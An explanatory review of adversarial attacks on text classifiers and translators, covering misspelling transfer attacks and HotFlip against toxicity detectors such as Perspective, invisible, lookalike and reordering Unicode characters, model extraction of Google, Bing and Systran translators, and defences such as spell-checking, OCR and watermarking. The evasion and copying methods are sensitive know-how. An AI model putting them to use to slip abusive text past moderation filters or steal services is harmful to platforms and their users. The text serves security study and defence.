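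Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, suggested that a change that fools one neural network can also fool another because networks trained on the same task all end up close to the same simple rule, a weighted sum of the inputs. To test this, they took images that one network had misclassified and showed them to two other models. A model close to a weighted sum gave the same wrong answer 55% of the time, compared with 16% for a model that works differently. They concluded that the shared rule explains a significant part of the transfer between models, but not all of it.

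For toxic text, transfer has a more concrete explanation. Any toxicity model has to learn that "stupid" is an insult, so an attacker's model will usually rely on the same words as the service. If both also split text into words, and neither has "stuipd" in its vocabulary, both miss the insult when it is misspelled that way. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) supports this with experiments that varied one feature of the models at a time. The choice of tokens (characters, word pieces or words) affected transfer more than the type of network, the embeddings or the model's size.

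This makes some transfer results less surprising. Gao and colleagues found that texts altered to fool one model reduced the accuracy of others from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. All the models in that test were closely related and split text into words.

### Transfer to the toxicity services

Li and colleagues trained three toxicity models of their own on the Wikipedia comments. The simplest was logistic regression, which gives each feature of the text a fixed weight and adds the weights up. The other two were a convolutional network and an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order and keeps a running memory of them. The researchers used full access to each model to alter comments so that they fooled it, then sent the altered comments to the five detectors.

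| Source model | Source model itself | Perspective | IBM | fastText | Aylien | ParallelDots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 38.1% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 49.7% | 54.3% |
| Convolutional network | 82.5% | 26.4% | 27.1% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| LSTM | 94.8% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% | 28.1% |

Between 23% and 38% of the attacks worked on Perspective, compared with 60% when TextBugger could query it directly. But the attacker can prepare the text without querying Perspective, so query limits don't protect against these attacks.

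The high figures for Aylien and ParallelDots may overstate transfer. Both detectors misclassified more than a quarter of the unaltered comments, so some of the apparent transfer could be mistakes they would have made anyway. Perspective misclassified only 1.3% of the unaltered comments, so its figures are more trustworthy.

Attacks on Perspective transferred best from logistic regression. They transferred less well from a convolutional network, even though *Model Cards for Model Reporting* describes Perspective as one. A likely reason is that an attack on logistic regression can only lower the score by targeting words that are strong signs of toxicity in general, and those matter to every model. An attack on a more complex network can exploit quirks that no other model shares. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found a similar pattern with handwritten digits in *Transferability in Machine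 Learning*. Adversarial images made for one logistic regression model fooled others of the same type more than 94% of the time, while between neural networks the rate could be as low as 49%.

Copying the service gives better results than training on separate data, as the work on images would suggest. Shen and colleagues trained a copy of Perspective on the labels it gave to about 5,800 texts. The copy agreed with Perspective on 95.5% of test texts, and 47.1% of the attacks prepared on it fooled Perspective at the first attempt. They counted this as one query per attack, leaving out the 5,800 or so needed to build the copy. The direct attack took 329 queries per text, so copying saves queries only for someone who plans to attack with more than about 18 texts.

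### Estimating the best letter to change

An attacker who owns a model can also estimate the effect of many changes at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this for single letters.

The phrase "It's stupid and wrong" has 21 characters. If a model recognises 96 characters, testing every way to replace one character in the phrase would take 21 × 95 = 1,995 queries. HotFlip instead runs the model once and computes the gradient once.

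It uses the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. For a toxic comment, a common choice is

loss = −ln(toxicity score)

so a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and the loss rises as the score falls. The model represents each position in the text as a row of zeros with a single 1, which marks the character that is there. The gradient gives a number for every entry in the row, showing how fast the loss would rise if that entry increased. Replacing character a with character b turns a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1, so

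estimated rise in loss = gradient at b − gradient at a

With invented gradients for the word "idiot", three of the possible replacements might look like this:

| Replacement | Gradient at new character | Gradient at old character | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot → ixiot | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| idiot → ibiot | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| idiot → idi0t | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

HotFlip chooses "ixiot". The estimated new loss is 0.05 + 1.7 = 1.75, which corresponds to a toxicity score of 0.17. When the attacker runs the model on "ixiot", the score might instead be 0.45. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny step, and replacing a letter is a large step. An attacker can check the few most promising replacements by running the model on each, which is slower but more reliable.

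To change several letters, HotFlip repeats the calculation and keeps a shortlist of the most promising sequences of changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept ten when they attacked a character model that sorts news stories by topic. The model misclassified more than 90% of the altered stories with at least 90% confidence. Changing about 4% of the characters, on average, was enough to make it misclassify stories with a lower level of confidence. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the model's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

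So a model that reads characters isn't necessarily safe. It computes a new representation for a misspelled word instead of discarding it, and changing one letter can move that representation a long way. Crude misspellings give the attacker little control over where it ends up, but with the gradient, the attacker can choose the letter that does the most harm.

### Imitating an attack

HotFlip needs the model's gradient, which outsiders don't have for Perspective. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) instead ran HotFlip on their own model and trained a second network to imitate the attack.

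They first trained a toxicity model on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company had released. They then ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set until the model scored each below 0.15 for toxicity. At each step they recorded the text before the change, the position of the altered letter and its replacement. The second network learned from these records to read a text and predict the next change. This is a form of distillation, because the network learned how to attack from another system's output. Once trained, it needed no gradients and produced adversarial comments 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip at similar quality.

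Gil and colleagues then picked 136 toxic comments at random and used the network to alter each one until their own model scored it below 0.5. This meant changing about five letters per comment. Perspective's average score for the comments fell from 0.90 to 0.67.

They report that 42% of the comments were no longer labelled toxic, but this includes comments that became "uncertain", the label for scores between 0.3 and 0.7. A comment that dropped from 0.72 to 0.68 would count as a success, although a website that hides comments above 0.5 would still hide it. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with TextBugger's 60.1%.

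The attack worked better in the seven published examples than in the test as a whole. The examples ended at an average toxicity score of 0.26, compared with 0.67 overall. In one, replacing a single letter of a swear word lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.07.

Five people judged whether original and altered comments were toxic. They called 89.8% of the original toxic comments toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered comments came from a slightly different version of the network, which generally needed more changes to succeed, so the comments sent to Perspective were probably at least as readable.

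The imitation made the attack faster but may not have made it transfer better. Gil and colleagues reported no Perspective scores for comments altered by HotFlip itself, so the 42% may reflect how well changes to swear words carry over from one toxicity model to another.

### Spell-checking and adversarial training

Li and colleagues tested a context-aware Microsoft spell-checker as a defence. It reduced TextBugger's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 21% against Amazon and to 32% against Microsoft Azure. The drop was smaller against Perspective, from 60.1% to 35.6%. The checker seldom reversed whole-word replacements, because the new word is usually spelled correctly.

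Gao and colleagues found that a simple spelling corrector is less effective against DeepWordBug when the attack does more damage to each word. The attack had cut a news classifier's accuracy from 88% to between 12% and 15%. The corrector restored accuracy to 82% when the attack had inserted one letter into each chosen word, and to 62% when it had deleted one. When it had deleted two, accuracy recovered to only 34%, not much better than guessing among four topics. Two missing letters also make a word harder for people to read, but the researchers did not test how much harder.

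Both experiments favour the defence, because the attacks were prepared for a system without a spell checker. If the service corrected spelling before scoring, an attacker using the scores to guide the search would find that "idi0t" no longer lowered the score, and would instead choose changes that the checker misses.

Li and colleagues could test adversarial training only on their own three models, since an outsider can't retrain Perspective or Amazon's classifier. They added 2,000 altered texts to each model's training data. On toxic comments, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 28% for logistic regression, from 83% to 15% for the convolutional network and from 95% to 11% for the LSTM. Accuracy on ordinary comments changed by less than 3 points.

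These figures look much better than HotFlip's. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on altered stories and attacked it again, the attack's success rate fell only from 98% to 69%. But Li and colleagues measured how many altered texts still fooled the retrained models, apparently without searching for new ones. A model can learn to recognise one attack's typical misspellings and still have weaknesses that a new search would find.

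Adversarial training can make a model look safer than it is. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on slightly altered images and then attacked it with more heavily altered ones. Attacks computed on the classifier itself succeeded 43% of the time, but attacks computed on a substitute model succeeded 71% of the time. The training had left the classifier's weaknesses in place but made them harder to find using its own gradient, and attackers could still find them using the substitute's. When the researchers trained the classifier on heavily altered images instead, attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only 10% of the time.

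## What do invisible and lookalike characters do to these services?

A misspelling such as "idi0t" can fool a program, but a careful reader will notice it. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes changes that a reader can't see, because they alter the codes a computer uses to store the text but not how the text looks.

### Displayed text and encoded text

A computer stores text as a list of numbers. Unicode, the standard that almost all websites follow, gives each character its own number. For example, the Latin letter "a" is 97, and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is 1072. Some numbers stand for instructions, such as a backspace, which software carries out when it displays the text. It draws a shape for each of the others. Two pieces of text can therefore look the same to a reader but reach a classifier or translation system as different lists of numbers.

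Boucher and colleagues exploit this gap in four ways.

| Kind of change | Displayed text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | about | a, zero-width joiner, b, o, u, t |
| Homoglyph (lookalike) | paypal | p, Cyrillic "a", y, p, a, l |
| Reordering | 1234 | right-to-left override, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Deletion | coward | A, backspace, c, o, w, a, r, d |

Unicode has invisible characters because some writing systems need them, for instance to control whether neighbouring letters join. They don't change how an English word looks, but a model may treat them as unknown tokens, and they can split the word in two. Boucher and colleagues put an invisible character after the first letter of "about" in "And I think about my father." This left the fragment "bout", which is also a French word and appeared in the French translation. Another, after the "fat" in "father", produced a French phrase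 for body fat.

Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal". When a Cyrillic homoglyph replaced the Latin "a", it returned "папа", which is Russian for "dad".

Reordering relies on control characters meant for text that mixes languages such as English and Arabic. In "Send money to account 1234", the attacker stores the digits as 4321 and puts a control character before them so that they display from right to left. The reader sees 1234. The translation service copied the digits in their stored order and dropped the control character, so the French translation directed the money to account 4321 instead.

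Deletion hides extra letters by putting a backspace after each one. "You are a coward and a fool." scored 96.8% for toxicity. With five hidden letters it scored 8.2%, because the detector had received something closer to "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol." Boucher and colleagues tested Perspective and an open model from IBM, but they do not say which one produced these scores.

Deletion is the hardest of the four to use in practice. Most systems leave out the deleted letters when someone copies the displayed text. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues also found in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023) that the method leaves visible traces in most web browsers. An attacker would usually have to send the characters directly to the API.

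### Choosing where to put the characters

The attacker still has to decide which characters to insert and where. Boucher and colleagues used a search method called differential evolution, which needs only the target's output:

1. Make 32 versions of the text, each with a random set of insertions, and run them all through the target.
2. For each version, build a rival by combining the insertions of other versions. Keep whichever of the two does more damage.
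3. Repeat for up to ten rounds and return the most damaging version.

The researchers measured damage to a translation by counting the letters that would have to change to restore the original translation. For a classifier, they could use the probabilities it returned. They allowed zero to five insertions per text, counting each swap of two neighbouring characters as one insertion even though it takes ten control characters. The search as described needs about 350 queries, more than TextBugger's average of 194 on Perspective.

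Unlike TextBugger, the search can also work without scores. Boucher and colleagues tested this on an open model from Facebook that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tried to force each of the three answers in turn. With five insertions, they succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when they could see the model's probabilities, and 79.6% when they could see only its answer. Both figures overstate the attack's success, because one of the three answers was always the one the model would have given anyway. Without those cases, the success rate was about 70%. Hiding the probabilities gave almost no protection, although it might help more on a task where random insertions seldom change the label.

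### Results on open models

Most of these experiments used models that companies had published for anyone to download. When Facebook's English-to-French model translated the unaltered sentence about the father, its output matched the reference exactly, for a BLEU score of 100. One invisible character reduced the score to 19.3, two reduced it to 12.4 and three to 1.9. With five, the model repeated the French word for "and" dozens of times. Across their experiments, Boucher and colleagues concluded that one insertion could seriously harm a vulnerable model and that three made most models useless.

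Homoglyphs, reordering and deletion reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity model by up to 75% on a set of 250 toxic sentences. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the model's tokenizer ignores them. They also had no effect on two models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one that labels names in a text and one that identifies emotions. The other methods could force a chosen label on the name model up to 90.2% of the time and on the emotion model up to 79.2% of the time. The test for the name model was generous, since an attack counted as successful if the model gave the chosen label to any part of the text.

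Boucher and colleagues also found inputs that at least doubled the Facebook translator's running time. Reordering slowed it the most. The extra control characters give the model more to process, and the altered input may also cause it to produce a much longer output. The researchers suggest that many such requests sent at once could overload a commercial service, but they tested the slowdown only on the open model.

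### Results on live services

Because commercial translation costs money, Boucher and colleagues tested Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translator on only 20 short sentences and limited the search to three rounds. Both services translated worse as the number of insertions grew, and sentences altered to fool one service also harmed the other's translations. The team also tested Perspective on 50 toxic sentences, and it missed more of the toxicity as insertions increased. These samples are big enough to show that the services were vulnerable, but too small to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

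In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested more services on more text, but only with invisible characters. They used VADER, a free sentiment tool, to find the negative words in 1,094 hateful tweets. They inserted either one zero-width character in the middle of each negative word or one between every two adjacent letters. They did not search for better positions, so the attack needed no queries to the target.

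They ran the tweets through 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The table gives median scores for ten of them. A sentiment score of 1 is the most negative. The English-to-Italian translation score is the BLEU score between the translations of the altered and original tweets, so 100 means the characters made no difference.

| Service | Original | One per negative word | Between all its letters |
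|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity: Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment: Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment: Google Cloud | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentiment: IBM Watson | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Sentiment: Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Translation: Amazon | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Translation: IBM | 100 | 100 | 58 |
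| Translation: Google | 100 | 63 | 40 |
| Translation: Microsoft | 100 | 47 | 34 |

The remaining two services, which infer a writer's tone and personality, also changed their answers. Pajola and Conti count 11 of the 12 services as vulnerable, with Amazon Comprehend the only exception. Their count is strict because it includes any noticeable change. A website that hid comments scoring above 0.8 on Perspective would still have hidden more than half of the altered tweets. They classify eight services as badly affected and three as only slightly affected.

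Resistance to these characters depended more on the product than on the company. One such character per word hardly affected Microsoft's toxicity detector but lowered the score of Microsoft's sentiment service from 0.95 to 0.24.

To find out why, Pajola and Conti trained their own sentiment models and attacked them with the same method. In two neural networks that took whole words as input, the attack raised the share of negative tweets misclassified as positive from 6–7% to about 37%. It made no difference whether the network discarded unknown words or replaced them with the unknown token, because the negative word was lost either way. For networks that took characters as input, the result depended on how they handled unknown characters. When invisible characters separated every letter, the error rate of a network that replaced them with the unknown token rose from 7.6% to 21.3%. A network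 that discarded them was unaffected, because removing the invisible characters restores the original word. Pajola and Conti suspect that the most resistant commercial services worked this way.

Invisible characters can also produce a fluent but completely wrong translation. In one of Pajola and Conti's examples, Google Translate turned an altered "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". They did not aim for that translation, and they say their attack gives no control over the output.

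Attackers can send text containing invisible and lookalike characters to real phones. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that these characters survived transmission by SMS and its successor, RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

### Cleaning up the input

The obvious defence is to remove invisible characters before the model receives the text, which has little downside for English text. Pajola and Conti tried this with VADER. The attack had lowered VADER's median negativity score from 0.35 to 0, and removing the characters restored the original scores.

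But the list of characters to remove has to be complete. Pajola and Conti identified 24 that an attacker could use. Boucher (2024) found in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that Google's search engine ignored two common zero-width characters but not a third, the zero-width space. When he put that character between all the letters of a page, the page never appeared in the first results of an ordinary search for its title.

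Some languages also need these characters. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) notes that Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner extensively in prefixes, suffixes and compound words. Removing it would join letters that should stay apart and could give the model an unfamiliar spelling. A service could keep the character between Persian letters and remove it everywhere else, but its Persian users would then have less protection than its English users.

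Removing control characters doesn't work against reordering or deletion. If a service strips the direction control from the account number, it is left with 4321, the number the attacker wanted. If it strips the backspaces from the insult, the stray letters remain. The service has to apply the control characters, so that the model receives the text as a reader sees it. Applying backspaces does little harm, because ordinary text seldom contains them. Direction controls need more care, because computers store Arabic and Hebrew in reading order and display them from right to left. A program that copied the displayed characters from left to right would reverse every ordinary Arabic word.

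Adding the special characters to the model's vocabulary is not enough either. Boucher argues that text containing them would still be unlike most of the training data, and that reordered text would still reach the model in the wrong order.

Boucher and colleagues told the affected companies about the problem and suggested defences. More than two years later, the only change Boucher knew of was that Google Translate had become robust to invisible characters and homoglyphs, though direction controls still worked against it.

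### Mapping lookalikes

A service can replace each homoglyph with the ordinary character it resembles, using the same Unicode Consortium lists of lookalikes that Boucher and colleagues used for their attacks. But converting every Cyrillic "a" to a Latin one would damage Russian text.

Boucher suggests checking each word separately for mixed alphabets, because people often mix languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word. If one letter of "paypal" is Cyrillic and the rest are Latin, the service can replace the Cyrillic letter with its Latin lookalike or flag the word. Discarding mixed words would be a mistake, since attackers could then remove any word from the input by putting a single foreign letter in it.

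The rule fails when every letter comes from the same foreign alphabet. The Russian word for "litter" looks exactly like the English word "cop", and only the surrounding text can show which one the writer meant. The rule also misses lookalikes within one alphabet. In 2000, scammers stole PayPal passwords using a web address that replaced the final "l" in "paypal" with a capital "i".

Models that use word pieces are still vulnerable to homoglyphs. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that replacing 5% of the characters let 13% of texts escape a detector of machine-written text, and replacing 20% let 41% escape. Larger changes had almost no further effect. The test did not target particular words, so searching for the most effective replacements might have let more texts escape. Language models can undo some of the substitutions. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial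 Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many homoglyphs, but not all.

### Reading the text as an image

A service can draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), the technology that turns scanned pages into text. The model then receives only what a person would see, and the service doesn't have to maintain lists of characters.

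Boucher and colleagues put this defence in front of the Facebook translator and retested their altered sentences. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. Searching for new alterations would not have helped with the first three, because the altered and original texts produce the same image. Homoglyphs can differ slightly in shape from the characters they replace, and the OCR program sometimes misread them.

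The OCR program also misread some ordinary text, which lowered the translator's BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. It adds computing time to every request. In a service that works in many languages, the program has to guess from context whether a word that looks like "cop" is English or Russian, because the image loses the character codes that distinguished them.

Diacritics, the small marks in letters such as "ñ" and "è", are a more serious weakness. Unicode lets a writer add them to almost any letter. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) used a similar evolutionary search to find where a few added marks would confuse an OCR program from Microsoft. When this program read the texts and passed its output to IBM's toxicity model, the model classified 87.6% of unaltered texts correctly. Two added marks per text lowered that to below 50%, and five lowered it to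 31.8%.

A translator that reads images without converting them back into text did not do much better. Five marks lowered its score on chrF, which measures translation quality by matching sequences of characters, from 57.9 to 24.5.

Unlike the earlier changes, these marks are visible, so the researchers asked 200 people to judge 12 altered sentences. Three of these were insults that the defended models had missed, and 94% to 96% of the readers still recognised each one as toxic. The researchers had picked the sentences by hand, so other altered texts may be harder to read. OCR still makes the attack harder to hide from human moderators, who can see that a comment covered in stray accents is odd.

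A service could remove the marks before drawing the text, but many languages depend on them. Removing the tilde from the Spanish word "año" ("year"), for example, produces "ano" ("anus"), which could distort a toxicity score. A more selective filter could keep combinations with their own Unicode number, such as "ñ", and remove the other marks. This would protect Spanish, French and German, but it would damage text in languages such as Yoruba, which use some combinations that have no single number.

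## How were commercial translators copied from their outputs?

Anyone who can query a service can save its answers and train a model on them. Papernot and colleagues copied digit classifiers this way, and Shen and colleagues copied Perspective, both to prepare attacks. The owner of a copy can also stop paying for the original service or sell a cheaper one. Translators are an obvious target because companies charge for them and each query returns a whole sentence to train on.

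### Distillation and copying

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies often do this with their own translators, for example to make a smaller one. An outsider who copies a service also trains a student, called an imitation model, but has less information to use.

The main loss is the probabilities. Suppose a translator has written "The house is" and gives the next word a probability of 0.55 for "large", 0.40 for "big" and 0.05 for "tall". (These numbers are invented.) The translator's owner can train the student to reproduce all three, so one sentence teaches it that "big" is nearly as good. An outsider sees only "large" and has to treat it as the right answer. Training then minimises

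loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)

where q₁ is the probability that the copy gives to the first token of the service's translation, q₂ the probability it gives to the second, and so on. If the copy gives "large" a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. At 0.55 it adds only 0.60. The copy can still learn that "big" is acceptable, but only from other sentences in which the service happened to choose it.

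Unlike the owner, an outsider also has to guess the service's design and find sentences to replace its training data. These sentences may come from a different domain (a different kind of text, such as speeches instead of news), where the service makes more mistakes for the copy to learn.

### Copying with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that the choice of queries can matter very little. BERT is a language model that Google had released for anyone to download and adapt. The researchers adapted it to four tasks, treated the adapted models as closed services, and trained fresh copies of BERT on their answers.

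Some of the researchers' queries were random sequences of words from Wikipedia. For a model that finds answers in a passage, they generated a nonsense passage and made a question from randomly chosen words in it, with a word such as "what" at the start and a question mark at the end. Other queries used real Wikipedia text, but the questions about it were still scrambled.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
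|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find answers in a passage (F1, out of 100) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | failed | 72.7% |

The yes-or-no result is the weakest, because always giving the commoner answer would score 62.1%.

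Nonsense queries work because the attacker's model starts from BERT, which was already trained on English, so the queries only have to convey the task. When Krishna and colleagues copied the passage model using a network without that training, the copy scored 79.5 with real questions but only 55.9 with random words. People could make little sense of the nonsense questions. Even when several versions of the original model gave the same answer, human readers gave that answer less than a quarter of the time.

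Hiding the probabilities gave almost no protection, because copies trained on labels alone lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Adding noise to the probabilities can even reduce the service's accuracy more than the copy's. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) added enough noise to cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy from 85.5% to 63.2%, but its copy's accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 82.7%. They estimated that their cheapest copy cost $7.10, although it was 88.2% accurate, compared with 97.1% for the original.

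All of these were laboratory tests. The researchers copied models they owned and calculated the costs from the price lists of real services.

### Practice on home-made translators

Wallace and colleagues also began in the laboratory, where they could vary one condition at a time. They trained German-to-English translators on TED talks and then copied them. Some of the models were Transformers, the design behind most current translators and language models, and others were convolutional networks. In the hardest tests, they took their queries from European Parliament proceedings instead of TED talks and used three times as many queries.

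| Original | Copy | Queries | Original's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | Talks | 34.6 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Parliament | 34.6 | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Talks | 34.6 | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Parliament | 34.6 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| Convolutional | Transformer | Talks | 34.3 | 34.2 | 69.7 |

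Every copy came within 0.8 BLEU of its original. The parliamentary queries slowed the learning but didn't prevent it. When the queries came from the talks, the copy learned faster from the original's translations than the original had learned from human ones, probably because machine translations are simpler, whereas human translators translate the same phrase in many different ways.

The last column gives the copy's BLEU score against the original's translations, so it measures how similar the two sets of translations are, not how good they are. A copy can translate as well as the original without producing very similar translations.

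For comparison, the researchers trained two Transformers on the same talks that differed only in their random starting values, and their translations agreed at 62.1. A copy that agrees with its original at 69.7 therefore reproduces traits of that model that the shared training data can't explain. The copy with both a different design and different queries translated nearly as well as its original but agreed with it at only 63.2, barely more than the two separately trained models agreed with each other.

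### Google, Bing and Systran

The researchers then had each commercial service translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German and trained a large Transformer on each set of translations. The sentences came from WMT14, a public collection for translation research. If a service had trained on WMT14, it would have done unusually well on those sentences, and none did.

They also copied Google's Nepali-to-English translator, using about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from other web pages. The other services either didn't offer this pair or translated it badly.

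| Test | Service | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, English to German | Google | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| | Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| | Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| TED talks, English to German | Google | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| | Bing | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| | Systran | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Nepali to English | Google | 22.1 | 22.0 |

The three German copies had the same design and learned from the same English sentences, but on news Bing's copy scored 4.8 points more than Systran's, almost the same as the gap between the two services. The difference must have come from the services' translations. The Nepali result may be the most valuable commercially, because the copy was far better than the best public system for that pair, which scored only 15.1.

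The experiment covered two language pairs, so a company that wanted to copy all of Google Translate would have to collect data for many more languages. An average BLEU score could also hide differences on rare names or specialised vocabulary.

On the news test, the copies' agreement with Google, Bing and Systran was 65.6, 67.7 and 69.0 BLEU. The 62.1 for two independently trained models came from German-to-English talks, and BLEU scores from different languages and tests aren't comparable. Wallace and colleagues give no score for independently trained English-to-German models.

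One of their examples suggests that the copies learned errors particular to each system. Systran translated "an extraordinarily banal boson" as though the particle were a son ("Sohn"), and its copy made the same mistake. Bing left "messenger" in English later in the same sentence, and so did its copy. These errors matter much more to someone looking for inputs that fool the original than to someone who wants to sell translations.

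### The ten-dollar estimate

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for an English-to-German copy could cost as little as $10. This assumes that the copier uses the free demonstration page on a service's website and automates it with the cheapest rented computers:

4,468,840 sentences × 5 seconds = 6,207 machine-hours

6,207 hours × $0.0016 per hour ≈ $10

One machine would need more than eight months, but an attacker could rent many at once. The estimate also depends on the website not limiting free queries, which the researchers say was true of many demonstration pages. At official prices, translating the same text would have cost $12,803 with Google or $6,000 with Bing. None of these figures includes the cost of labor or of training the copy.

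Even the official prices are low for a company that wants to enter the market. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2011 dispute as evidence that the threat is real. Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results into Bing, and Microsoft denied it.

### Copies that beat the original

A copy can also translate better than the service it imitates. Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, had Google and Bing translate German legal texts and German versions of the Koran into English. They trained a separate copy for each kind of text, starting from mBART, a public model already trained on many languages.

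| Texts | Service copied | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Google | 30.43 | 31.99 | $6,822 |
| Law | Bing | 34.22 | 35.45 | $3,396 |
| Law | Both | – | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | Google | 14.31 | 14.63 | $1,211 |
| Koran | Bing | 13.24 | 13.71 | $590 |
| Koran | Both | – | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Every copy did better than the service or services it was copied from, because it had a narrower job. Google and Bing have to translate all kinds of text, while the legal copy was trained on two million sentences of law and tested on the same kind of text.

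Training can also filter out some of the service's errors. Suppose a service translates a legal term correctly in seven sentences out of ten and makes a different mistake in each of the other three. The correct translation is the only consistent pattern, so the copy will tend to learn it. If the service always makes the same mistake, the copy will learn that mistake. Using two services helps when they make different mistakes. Combining Google and Bing didn't help with legal text, where Google was much weaker and the copy trained on both did worse than the copy trained on Bing alone.

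The gains were much larger for sentiment classification. On financial texts, Google's service classified 68% correctly and IBM's 59%. A copy trained on the outputs of both classified 90% correctly, and it needed few enough queries that they were free.

mBART's earlier training may explain part of the improvement in translation. But Xu and colleagues also copied two translators of their own without using a pretrained model, and the copies still gained slightly on legal texts. The better original scored 24.33 and the best copy 25.74. A model trained on human translations of legal texts scored 38.52, so copying closed only about a tenth of the gap. Human translations are expensive, though. The researchers estimated that they would cost $1.6 million for the legal texts, more than 150 times as much as querying both services.

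### Proving that a model is a copy

Services can't easily stop copying by watching for suspicious queries. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised their nonsense queries about 99% of the time, but the queries sent to the translators were ordinary sentences. A service that refused unfamiliar text would also turn away honest customers. Researchers have therefore tried to prove copying afterwards by putting a watermark (a hidden, recognisable pattern) into the service's answers.

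A service can watermark its model's outputs with deliberate mistakes. Krishna and colleagues had a model give a wrong answer to one query in a thousand and kept a list of those queries. A copy trained for ten passes over its data repeated 87% of the wrong answers on one task, compared with 3% for a copy trained without them. The first copy's overall accuracy was only one point lower. But the service has to give some honest customers wrong answers, and a copier can make the copy repeat fewer of them by training it further on other data.

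A translator can hide a watermark without making mistakes, because most sentences have several good translations. Google researchers had already used this for a different purpose, to keep Google's own translations out of its training data. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) reported that website translation tools had produced about half of the Tagalog–English text that Google was collecting from the web.

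The method used a secret function that turns text into a string of ones and zeros, normally about half of each. The system generated 100 candidate translations of each sentence and favored good translations whose strings had unusually many ones. One sentence is too little evidence to identify the source, but a document with far more ones than chance would produce probably came from Google.

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler watermark for catching copiers. The service keeps a secret list of common adjectives and their synonyms, and always uses one secretly chosen word from each group. For example, it might always write "outstanding" instead of "great". A copy trained on these translations picks up the same preferences.

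To test a suspect translator, the company counts how often it uses the chosen words. If each group has three words, an innocent translator should use the chosen one about a third of the time. Suppose the suspect's output contains 24 words from the list and 22 are the chosen ones. The probability of a result at least this high is

P(X ≥ 22) = Σ C(24, i) × (1/3)^i × (2/3)^(24−i), for i = 22, 23 and 24

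where C(24, i) is the number of ways to pick i words out of 24. The sum is about 4 in a billion, and doubling it to allow for unusually low counts as well gives a p-value of about 8 in a billion. In their test on German-to-English translation, He and colleagues found that a copy used the chosen words 92% of the time, with a p-value below 10 in a billion. The watermark lowered the copy's BLEU score by only 0.2, and remained detectable when just 10% of the training data came from the watermarked service. It did cause some odd English. One summary turned "a great deal" into "a outstanding deal".

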